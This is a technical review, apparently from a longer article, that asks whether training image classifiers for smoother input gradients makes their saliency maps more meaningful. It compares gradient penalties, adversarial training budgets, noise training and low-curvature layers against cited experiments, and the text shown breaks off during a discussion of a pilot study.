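# Does Training for Smoother Input Gradients Make Saliency Maps More Meaningful?

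## Saliency maps, input gradients and the meanings of smooth

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel of a picture influences an image classifier's output. Engineers use such maps to check, for example, whether a model that labels a photograph "gazelle" responds to the animal or to the grass behind it. The simplest kind displays the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel. For ordinary networks these maps look grainy, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes them as noisy and cluttered. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, often gives sharper and sparser maps. Researchers have not settled why, though *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026) derives an explanation for networks with two layers. Many authors conclude that a smoother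 model gives a more meaningful map, but they use "smooth" and "meaningful" in several senses, and a result about one sense may not hold for another.

### From class scores to a picture

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values x and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, S_c(x), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

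P_c(x) = exp S_c(x) / Σ_k exp S_k(x)

During training, a loss function compares the probabilities with the correct label y. The usual loss is −log P_y(x), which is close to zero when the correct class has probability close to one. Training adjusts the network's weights until the loss is low across many labelled images.

The input gradient keeps the weights fixed and varies the image. It is the vector of derivatives of the model's output or loss with respect to each input pixel. One backward pass through the network yields all of its entries. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated its use with a linear model, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w is plainly the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that linear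 function are the derivatives. The plain gradient map is therefore

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

A large entry marks a pixel where a tiny change moves the score of class c a lot. It does not measure the effect of removing the pixel, which is a much bigger change.

Turning M_c(x) into a picture takes several more choices. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, also found absolute values clearer on photographs, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background give gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is worth keeping. They also noticed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest and can make the rest of the map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues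 (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the full procedure, which ends by rescaling the map to between 0 and 1. This matters for claims about smoother training because rescaling removes the overall size of the gradient, so a method that shrank every derivative by the same factor would leave every picture unchanged.

A saliency map also depends on whether one differentiates a score or the loss. The gradient of the loss, −log P_y, is a weighted sum of the score gradients, in which the weight of class c is P_c, or P_c − 1 if c is the correct class y. When the model is nearly certain of the right answer, all these weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient is small even if the score gradients are large. Score gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that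 adding the same function of the image to every class score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, but can change the score gradients arbitrarily. For example, adding a thousand times the brightness of the top left pixel to every score would make that pixel stand out in the saliency map without changing the classifier's predictions or confidence.

### Saturation, noise and two repairs

The plain gradient can miss a pixel that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-pixel example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0 and is the commonest building block of image networks. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, the derivative is zero, and the gradient map gives no credit to the only pixel there is. Their remedy, integrated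 gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image b, often a black one, to the image x. Pixel i receives

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the pixel gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general, the attributions (the credit each pixel gets for the prediction) add up to S_c(x) − S_c(b), a property called completeness. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black camera get no credit even when the model recognises the camera. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that their method is the only path method that treats interchangeable pixels alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs apply only within a class of methods fixed in advance.

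Graininess is a separate trouble, and one more sum shows how it can arise. Take a model with a single pixel and the score

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x)

Plotted from 0 to 1, this is a rising line with a fine ripple that stays within 0.1 of x. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −9 to 11. The slope falls from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.031, although the score changes by only 0.03. Differentiation multiplies a ripple's amplitude by its frequency, so a ripple too small to matter to the prediction can dominate the derivative. If thousands of pixels each had a ripple out of step with the others, the map would be a scatter of large positive and negative values, and the steady slope of 1 would be very hard to see.

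Real networks behave somewhat like this. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person and the model classifies every point on it correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at each border, and ordinary training rewards correct outputs but does not directly reward steady gradients. Depth may add to the problem. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients in plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as layers are added, and that shortcut connections between layers greatly reduce the effect. That analysis covers untrained networks, so it can only suggest how trained ones behave.

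SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, leaves the model alone and averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

They judged the results by eye, preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score over such noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives an ordinary gradient map of a different, blurrier function, up to sampling error. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between that function and the real model as the drawback of the cleaner picture.

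Whether smoothing has a drawback depends on whether the grain in saliency maps is really noise, and that remains open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects features of the model or a limit of the method. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) investigated this by covering the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values. The patch carried no information about the label, and accuracy hardly changed, yet the trained network's saliency maps highlighted it. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. It seems safer to conclude only that the derivative on the patch correctly gives the function's slope, and that the network reacts, at least locally, to pixels that cannot help it. This fits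 Kim and colleagues' own hypothesis that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output.

### Four properties called smooth

Researchers use "smooth" to describe a small gradient, a gradient that changes slowly as the image changes, a small Lipschitz constant, and a map in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For a differentiable function, it equals the greatest length of the gradient, so a small Lipschitz constant guarantees small gradients everywhere. Few of the other implications between these four properties hold. The table uses an image of four pixels in a row, x₁ to x₄, whose sum is s.

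| Score function | Small gradient at the image | Gradient changes slowly | Small Lipschitz constant | Neighbouring pixels alike in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × (x₁ + x₃) | yes | yes, it is constant | yes, about 0.014 | no: 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0 |
| 100 × s | no | yes, it is constant | no, 200 | yes |
| s + 0.1 sin(100s), at an image where the slope is zero | yes | no | no, 22 | yes |
| 0.01 × ReLU(s), at an image where s is just above zero | yes | no, it drops to zero at s = 0 | yes, 0.02 | yes |

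The striped map in the top row comes from a very smooth function. The sine function, by contrast, can have a zero gradient at one image and a large gradient at another that looks the same, so we learn little about the gradient between images by measuring it at a few of them.

Slow change of the gradient goes by the name of low curvature. The obvious measure is the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but doubling a function doubles its Hessian without making the function any more bent. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divided by the size of the gradient:

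C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a small step, the relative change in the gradient is then at most about the length of the step times C. Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, show the two quantities coming apart in real networks. A standard network had an average gradient length of 19.7 and a curvature of 271. A network they had designed and trained for low curvature had a gradient length of 22.0 and a curvature of 70, with practically the same accuracy. So the curvature fell by about three quarters and the gradient did not shrink at all. The separation is less clean in the other direction, since a penalty on the size of the gradient more than halved the gradient and, to the surprise of Srinivas and colleagues, cut the curvature to 89 as well.

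High curvature can leave saliency maps open to manipulation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph almost invisibly and kept the network's output about the same, but turned the saliency map into a picture of a sentence announcing the manipulation. They traced this to the geometry of the network's function and derived a limit on how far such manipulation can go.

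Evenness between neighbouring pixels describes how values are arranged across the map. Smilkov and colleagues distinguished it from the size of the gradient in 2017, when they suggested a penalty on large derivatives and, as a further idea, a penalty on differences between the derivatives of adjacent pixels. Evenness also differs from sparsity, which means that most of the map is near zero. A map with a few isolated bright dots is sparse but very uneven.

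In practice, the layout of the map seems to depend on how sharply the function bends. Mehrpanah and colleagues distinguish how frequently the map changes across its width and height from how frequently the model's output changes as pixel values vary. They argue that for images, where nearby pixels tend to have similar values, the high end of one spectrum follows the high end of the other. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how much they had rounded off the kink in the ReLU. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two sizes, sharper kinks gave maps with more fine grain on average. That is decent evidence for a link in networks of this type, but the two properties are still different, as the striped map shows.

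### Four properties called meaningful

People who call a saliency map meaningful may mean that it resembles the image, marks the parts that identify the class, is faithful to the model, or helps a person do something. Each claim requires different evidence.

Resemblance is the easiest to measure, because it takes only the map and the picture. But a map can easily resemble the picture for reasons unrelated to the model. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and Smilkov and colleagues warned that an edge in the picture can then appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

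To test whether a map marks the parts of an image that identify the class, researchers need a person to mark those parts, usually by drawing a box round the object. Simonyan and colleagues combined their maps with a colour-based segmentation step and entered the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their network, trained without boxes, had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on object locations. The grainy gradients therefore contained information about where objects are. But a classifier may rely on something other than the object. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises cars by the highway behind them. An accurate map of that model would highlight the road and score badly against the box.

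Faithfulness is the extent to which a map shows what the model relies on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrasted it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need one. The usual alternative is to alter the pixels with the highest values in the map and see whether the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images look unnatural, and that the score may drop simply because the network has never seen anything like them.

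Testing whether an explanation helps people requires experiments in which they use it to do a task, but an explanation can help them without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the answer, and so do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the system reached that answer. An explanation can also be faithful but useless, like a complete list of a network's weights, which describes the model perfectly but which nobody can make sense of.

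## Training methods that smooth the input gradient

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients change how the saliency map is computed, not the network. The alternative is to train a network whose plain gradient is smoother, by adding a penalty to the loss, altering the training images or restricting the layers. These methods make the gradient smooth in different senses, and most don't directly encourage similar gradient values at neighbouring pixels.

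### Penalties on the gradient

The oldest method, gradient regularisation, adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss:

L(x, y) + λ‖g‖₂², where g = ∂L/∂x

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the method in 1992 as "double backpropagation" for networks with a squared-error loss, and used it to improve performance on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez restated it for the loss −log P_y in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The penalty makes the gradient small at the training images.

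The older name describes the computation. Training requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight w, but the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the image. Differentiating again gives

∂‖g‖₂²/∂w = 2 Σᵢ gᵢ × ∂²L/∂w∂xᵢ

Each second derivative measures how much the gradient at pixel i would change if the weight changed. Software can compute the sum without storing every term by running one backward pass to get g and then backpropagating through that pass. This is slower than ordinary training. Drucker and Le Cun derived their formulas only for networks with one hidden layer, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives general ones. In a ReLU network, g jumps at the borders between linear pieces, so the penalised loss jumps too, although the same paper argues that the jumps cause little trouble in practice.

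A more serious weakness is that the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which can be zero even where the output changes steeply with the input. For a one-pixel model f(x) = wx with loss ½(wx − y)², the loss gradient is w(wx − y). If the only training example is x = 0.01 with y = 1, the weight w = 100 fits it exactly, so the loss, its gradient and the penalty are all zero, although the output has a slope of 100. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an earlier warning that the penalty has little effect on examples the network already classifies well. It instead penalises the absolute derivatives of every output.

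Jacobian regularisation also works on the outputs. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries:

λ Σ_c Σᵢ (∂S_c/∂xᵢ)²

Penalizing the sum of squared gradients over all class scores acts on the same gradients that saliency maps usually display. Computing this sum directly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for a typical ImageNet classifier. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* cuts the calculation by roughly a third for ReLU and similar activation functions. Random sampling saves far more computation. If r is a list of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the squared gradient of the single number Σ_c r_c S_c(x) equals the full sum on average, because the cross terms average to zero. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017)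 compares several gradient penalties and names double backpropagation and penalizing the gradient of a random projection of the scores as the most promising for classification.

It is also possible to avoid second derivatives altogether. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, run one backward pass to find the direction d in which the loss rises fastest, take a short step of length h along it, and measure the rise:

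‖g‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

The right-hand side contains only ordinary losses at two nearby images, so if d is held fixed, a second ordinary backward pass gives the weight update. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty took about 5 hours, compared with 2 for an ordinary network and 12 for the slower of the paper's two adversarially trained networks. The penalty also raised the error on unaltered images from 4.4 per cent to 8.0 per cent with λ = 0.1, and to 20.3 per cent with λ = 1. On ImageNet, the stronger penalty raised the training time from 20 to 34 hours and the top-five error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses) from 6.9 to 10.3 per cent.

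Because the step is finite, the measured rise depends partly on how much the gradient changes between x and x + hd, so the penalty also discourages that change. Finlay and Oberman found that both their penalty and adversarial training reduced the size of the gradient and the error of a linear approximation to the loss. Srinivas and colleagues similarly found that a penalty on gradient size also lowered curvature.

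But a small gradient at the training images guarantees little about other images. It also doesn't guarantee a different saliency map, because rescaling the map removes the gradient's overall size. A penalty changes the rescaled map only if it changes the relative sizes of the derivatives at different pixels. Whether it does depends on how it measures the gradient, which is easiest to see in adversarial training.

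### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst altered version that a budget allows. It chooses the weights to minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A per-pixel (ℓ∞) limit allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, while a Euclidean (ℓ2) limit allows the whole change to have length at most ε. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so it has to be approximated. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, to x + ε sign(g). Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Each step needs another backward pass, which is why Finlay and Oberman's seven-step version took almost six times as long as ordinary training.

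For a small change, the loss is close to a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The worst change is the one that makes the sum largest. Under a per-pixel budget, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. It then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, ε‖g‖₁. Under a Euclidean budget, the best use of a fixed length is to point δ along g, which gives ε‖g‖₂. For any other way of measuring δ, the answer is ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ over all changes v of size at most one. So

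worst loss within the budget ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖\*

For a two-pixel image with gradient g = (0.3, −0.1) and ε = 0.1, the worst per-pixel change is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The gradient has length √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.316, so the worst Euclidean change is about (0.095, −0.032), which raises the loss by about 0.032. Minimising the worst loss therefore means minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient, and the penalty depends on whether ε limits each pixel's change or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

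In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) bound the error of this approximation for a Euclidean budget ε. If the loss gradient changes by at most κ per unit of distance, the error is at most κε²/2. The approximation is good when the budget is small or the loss is nearly linear. Otherwise, the search also finds loss increases caused by curvature, so adversarial training discourages curvature as well as slope within a distance ε of each training image.

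The penalty here is the length of the gradient, while double backpropagation uses the squared length. The square appears if we replace the hard limit on the size of the change δ by subtracting ‖δ‖²/(2ρ) from the loss being maximised. To first order, a change of size t then increases this objective by at most t‖g‖\* − t²/(2ρ). This bound is greatest at t = ρ‖g‖\*, where it equals ρ‖g‖\*²/2. Finlay and Oberman also account for curvature and show that gradient regularisation minimises an upper bound on this version of the adversarial loss.

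Adversarial training also works through the gradient of the loss, so it has the same problem with well-fitted examples. Gong and colleagues connect the penalty to saliency maps by noting that, when the network fits the training data, the loss gradient is roughly minus the gradient of the correct class's probability. This is true, but both gradients are then close to zero. Searching for a worst-case image helps somewhat, because the correct class has lower probability there and the loss gradient is less likely to vanish.

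### Sparse gradients from a per-pixel budget

The gradients (0.3, −0.1) and (0.316, 0) have the same Euclidean length, so a Euclidean budget penalises them equally. Under a per-pixel budget with ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.04 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so concentrating the gradient on one pixel lowers the penalty. The difference grows with more pixels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the per-pixel penalty for a gradient spread evenly over all the values is about 388 times that for a gradient of the same Euclidean length concentrated on one value. The two penalties also differ for weak pixels. Reducing an entry of 0.1 by a tiny amount lowers the per-pixel penalty as much as reducing an entry of 0.3 by the same amount, but it lowers the Euclidean penalty only a third as much.

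Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed how adversarial training changes the weights of one-layer networks. They defined the strength a of a feature as its average product with the label, with labels of +1 and −1 and the feature centred between the two classes. If a feature's weight already has the right sign, the average change in the weight's size after one step of adversarial training is at most a positive factor times (a − ε). With ε = 0.1, the weight of a feature of strength 0.05 therefore shrinks on average, while that of a feature of strength 0.3 can grow. The theorem assumes that the feature, or a group of features, is independent of the rest once the label is known, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels in photographs.

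In a one-layer network, sparse weights give sparse attributions. To test whether this holds in deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the standard way to make them sparse. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all attributions have the same size and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the attribution. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 points, while the weight penalty raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On two tabular datasets with one-layer models, the methods did about equally well. So sparse attributions in deep networks do not seem to come just from sparse weights. The accuracy loss was sometimes larger, reaching 4.7 points on Fashion-MNIST. The attributions were computed with integrated gradients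 and a related method, DeepSHAP, so the results support a claim about plain gradient maps only indirectly.

More direct evidence came in October 2026. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* analyses a close variant of adversarial training for two-layer networks. As the data and the number of neurons grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained network approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it approaches one that minimises the average of ‖∇f‖₁ plus a measure of the network's complexity. The experiments use the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which for d entries is

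H(g) = (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

H is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero. For (0.3, −0.1) it is 0.36. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant leaves H unchanged, so shrinkage alone cannot raise it. On CIFAR-10, larger per-pixel budgets gave sparser gradients. Larger Euclidean budgets changed the size of the gradients but left H about the same or slightly lower, and weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, hardly affected H. This is good evidence that the shape of the budget, rather than robustness in general, causes the sparsity. However, the gradients were not strictly sparse, since most entries in an ImageNet network were very close to zero but very few were exactly zero.

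### Designing the budget

If a per-pixel budget produces a penalty on ‖g‖₁, other budgets should produce other penalties. Gong and colleagues turn this into a recipe. They first choose a penalty h\*(g) that a desirable map would keep low, and then train on the changes δ that maximise L(x + δ, y) − h(δ), where h is the convex conjugate of h\*:

h(δ) = the largest value of Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ − h\*(g) over all g

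To first order, the maximum equals L(x, y) + h\*(g), so the network trains under the chosen penalty without any second derivatives.

One of their penalties is meant to produce connected maps. It divides the image into patches, takes the Euclidean length of the gradient within each patch and adds up the lengths. The matching budget limits the length of the change in each patch separately. For example, if four pixels in a row are divided into two patches of two, the gradients (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) have the same sum of absolute values, 0.6, and the same length. But the patch penalty is 0.42 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so it favours a gradient concentrated in one patch. Another penalty, the elastic net, combines ‖g‖₁ with ‖g‖₂², which should keep the pattern of bright pixels more stable.

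Gong and colleagues tested these on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They reported sparsity and DiffROAR. To compute DiffROAR, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the images and retrained a network, did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels, and compared the two accuracies. A higher score means that the top-ranked pixels carried more information about the label.

| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
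|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| Per-pixel budget, ε = 0.01 | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| Per-pixel budget, ε = 0.10 | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Patch budget, ε = 0.10 | 50.07 | 2.57 | 86.83 |
| Patch budget, ε = 1.00 | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

The per-pixel budget gave the sparsest maps, as the theory predicts, and a small budget did not reduce accuracy. But the sparsest maps had a DiffROAR score barely above that of standard training, and the strongest patch budget scored well below standard training. Sparser maps therefore did not reliably highlight more informative pixels. Each share of pixels removed was tested with three retrainings, so average differences of one or two points are modest evidence either way. Gong and colleagues do not measure connectedness, so their claim about it rests on the mathematics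 and on example pictures.

They also used artificial images in which they knew which area distinguished the class. Training with the per-pixel budget raised the share of highlighted pixels that fell in this area from 16 to 31 per cent, and the share of the area that the map highlighted from 44 to 65 per cent. It also dimmed the map over the part of the image that shows only where the object is. Training can therefore make a map mark the distinguishing detail better but the whole object worse.

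A final variant gives each pixel its own penalty, based on recordings of where bird experts looked in photographs. The overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the saliency maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33 to 51 per cent, while accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 per cent. Because the training used gaze maps as a target, this result shows that training can steer the gradient, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of smoothness. An unweighted Euclidean penalty provides a more informative comparison. With that penalty, the overlap stayed between 32 and 34 per cent at every strength, so shrinking the gradient alone did not move it towards the places where the experts looked.

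Gong and colleagues argue that training for structure is better than cleaning up the map afterwards. In their opening example, deleting the weak entries of an ordinary map raised its Gini index from 42 to 72 per cent, but the map kept only 17 per cent of its original score on a pixel-removal test. Elastic-net training reached a Gini index of 70 per cent and, they report, kept 100 per cent of the score. However, that score is measured against each network's own gradient map, so the trained network gets 100 per cent by definition. The comparison shows that the map faithfully displays the new network's gradient, but not that this gradient explains the new network any better than the old gradient explained the old one.

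The first-order theory does not easily explain another result from the same study. When Gong and colleagues added the penalty directly to the loss instead of using altered images, the maps remained unstructured, although Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier reported that a direct penalty made networks easier to interpret. Gong and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Another possibility is that the loss on altered images depends on the network's behaviour at a distance from the training image, while the penalty acts only at the image itself. A few example maps from one type of network are not enough to decide between these explanations.

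### Training with random noise

A simpler way to alter the training images is to add random noise. If the noise η has mean zero and variance σ² at each pixel, the first-order terms gᵢηᵢ cancel on average, and the second-order terms remain:

average of L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

For the loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative is (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − y) ∂²f/∂xᵢ². The second term averages to zero if the network's errors are as often positive as negative on similar images. The first term leaves a penalty of (σ²/2)‖∂f/∂x‖₂², so training with noise amounts to penalizing the squared gradient of the output. Finlay and Oberman credit this result to Bishop (1995).

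Adding noise takes almost no extra computation, but it is a much weaker test than a deliberately chosen change. A random change to an image with 150,528 values is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so its typical first-order effect on the loss is about 388 times smaller than that of the worst change of the same Euclidean length. This may be why Gong and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise produced maps that were less noisy than those from standard training but looked much worse than those from adversarial training.

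### Limits on curvature and slope

None of the methods so far targets curvature directly. Penalising the Hessian would do so, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that this means chaining the network's whole computation at least three times, and that it controls the curvature only at the training images. They limit the curvature of the layers instead. For two functions of one variable applied in turn, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

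f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + f₁′ × f₂″/f₂′

When one function is applied after another, the relative curvature of the combined function is the relative curvature of the first, plus that of the second multiplied by the slope of the first. Srinivas and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for networks of any depth. Limiting the curvature of the activation functions and the slopes of the linear layers keeps this bound low.

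For the bending, they replace ReLU with a rounded version of it:

s(x) = (1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2)

The activation function is log((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β, which is close to a ReLU when β is large and to the straight line x/2 when β is small. Its relative curvature never exceeds β. Without the division by 2, the function's value at zero would be (log 2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks and builds up from layer to layer. Each activation layer has its own learned β, under a penalty that pushes it down.

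To control the slopes, they use spectral normalisation, which divides the weights of each linear layer by the most that the layer can stretch any input. Training failed when they applied this fully to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard spread, so they let each of those layers stretch its input by up to a factor γ, which the network learns under a penalty. The method needs only ordinary backpropagation. It produces the low-curvature network whose gradients did not shrink, so it can steady a saliency map without reducing the derivatives behind it.

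Spectral normalisation is one of several ways to limit the Lipschitz constant. Parseval networks use a penalty to push each weight matrix towards preserving lengths, and the Cayley transform builds matrices that preserve them exactly. Such limits are useful because the constants of successive layers multiply. Fifty layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1.1 could together stretch them by a factor of 117, but layers with a constant of 1 cannot stretch them at all. The limit holds for every image, unlike a penalty applied only at the training images. Networks trained with an optimal-transport loss use layers of this kind.

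A Lipschitz limit makes curvature easier to control when the activation functions are smooth, but the gradient can still jump at the kink of a ReLU. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound on how fast the network's derivatives change is the sum of the bounds for its layers.

### Methods and senses of smooth

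| Method | Small gradient | Gradient changes slowly | Small Lipschitz constant | Neighbouring pixels alike | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | yes, for the loss at training images | partly | no guarantee | no | second derivatives or an extra pass; some accuracy |
| Jacobian regularisation | yes, for all scores at training images | not directly | no guarantee | no | up to one pass per class |
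| Adversarial training, Euclidean budget | yes, for the loss | partly, within the budget | no guarantee | no | several extra passes; accuracy |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel budget | yes, and sparser | partly, within the budget | no guarantee | no | several extra passes; accuracy |
| Adversarial training, patch budget | yes, summed over patches | partly, within the budget | no guarantee | partly, by concentrating the gradient in patches | an extra pass or more; some accuracy |
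| Noise training | yes, but weakly | partly | no guarantee | no | very little |
| Low-curvature layers | no | yes, for every image | limited through the layers | only indirectly | modified layers |
| Layers with Lipschitz constant 1 | yes, for every image | only with smooth activations | yes | no | restricted layers |

The column for neighbouring pixels is nearly empty because shuffling a gradient's entries among the pixels leaves its length and the sum of its absolute values unchanged. A penalty on either quantity is therefore the same whether those entries form an even map or a scattered one. The patch budget is an exception, because moving an entry from one patch to another changes the penalty, although the arrangement within each patch has no effect. When one of the other methods changes the layout of a map, the images and the structure of the network must have contributed. Mehrpanah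 and colleagues found that rounding the ReLU can change the layout. Smilkov and colleagues proposed a penalty on differences between adjacent derivatives, which would act on the layout directly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps inside the network.

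## How the maps look after smoother training

Most gradient penalties ignore how the gradient is laid out across the image, so only experiments can show whether they make saliency maps easier to read. In the early experiments, researchers mostly compared pictures side by side. Some were saliency maps, and others were images the researchers had altered by following a network's gradient. The altered images are easier to recognise but give less evidence about any single saliency map.

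### Gradient-regularised networks on digits and letters

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared ordinary training, gradient regularisation, adversarial training and distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the softened probabilities of an earlier network. They expected networks with smaller, less extreme gradients to be harder to fool and easier to interpret. They distrusted methods such as SmoothGrad because a network may really be sensitive to background pixels, and averaging the gradients would hide that fault.

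Their maps showed the gradient of

−(1/K) Σ_k log P_k(x)

where K is the number of classes. This quantity grows as the network becomes surer of one class, so the map marks pixels that affect the network's certainty, whichever class it favours. To Ross and Doshi-Velez, the maps of the gradient-regularised networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense than those of the ordinary and distilled networks. Adversarial training seemed to help only slightly. The improvement appeared whether they had penalised the gradient of the usual loss or the gradient on display, so it was not confined to the quantity they had trained the network to shrink. But they wrote that they could not "make any quantitative claims" about the maps.

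A pilot study tested a related question by showing 11 people digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different target digit. On MNIST the attack changed one or two pixels at a time, and on SVHN it took repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. The participants did not know the original labels. For each image, they gave the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give, or said no digit was plausible.

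| Share of answers (%) | Ordinary network | Gradient-regularised network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, read as the target | 2.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, read as the target | 40.0 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, mistake reasonable | 26.0 | 41.8 | 23.5 |
| SVHN, mistake reasonable | 63.3 | 81.5 | 25.4 |

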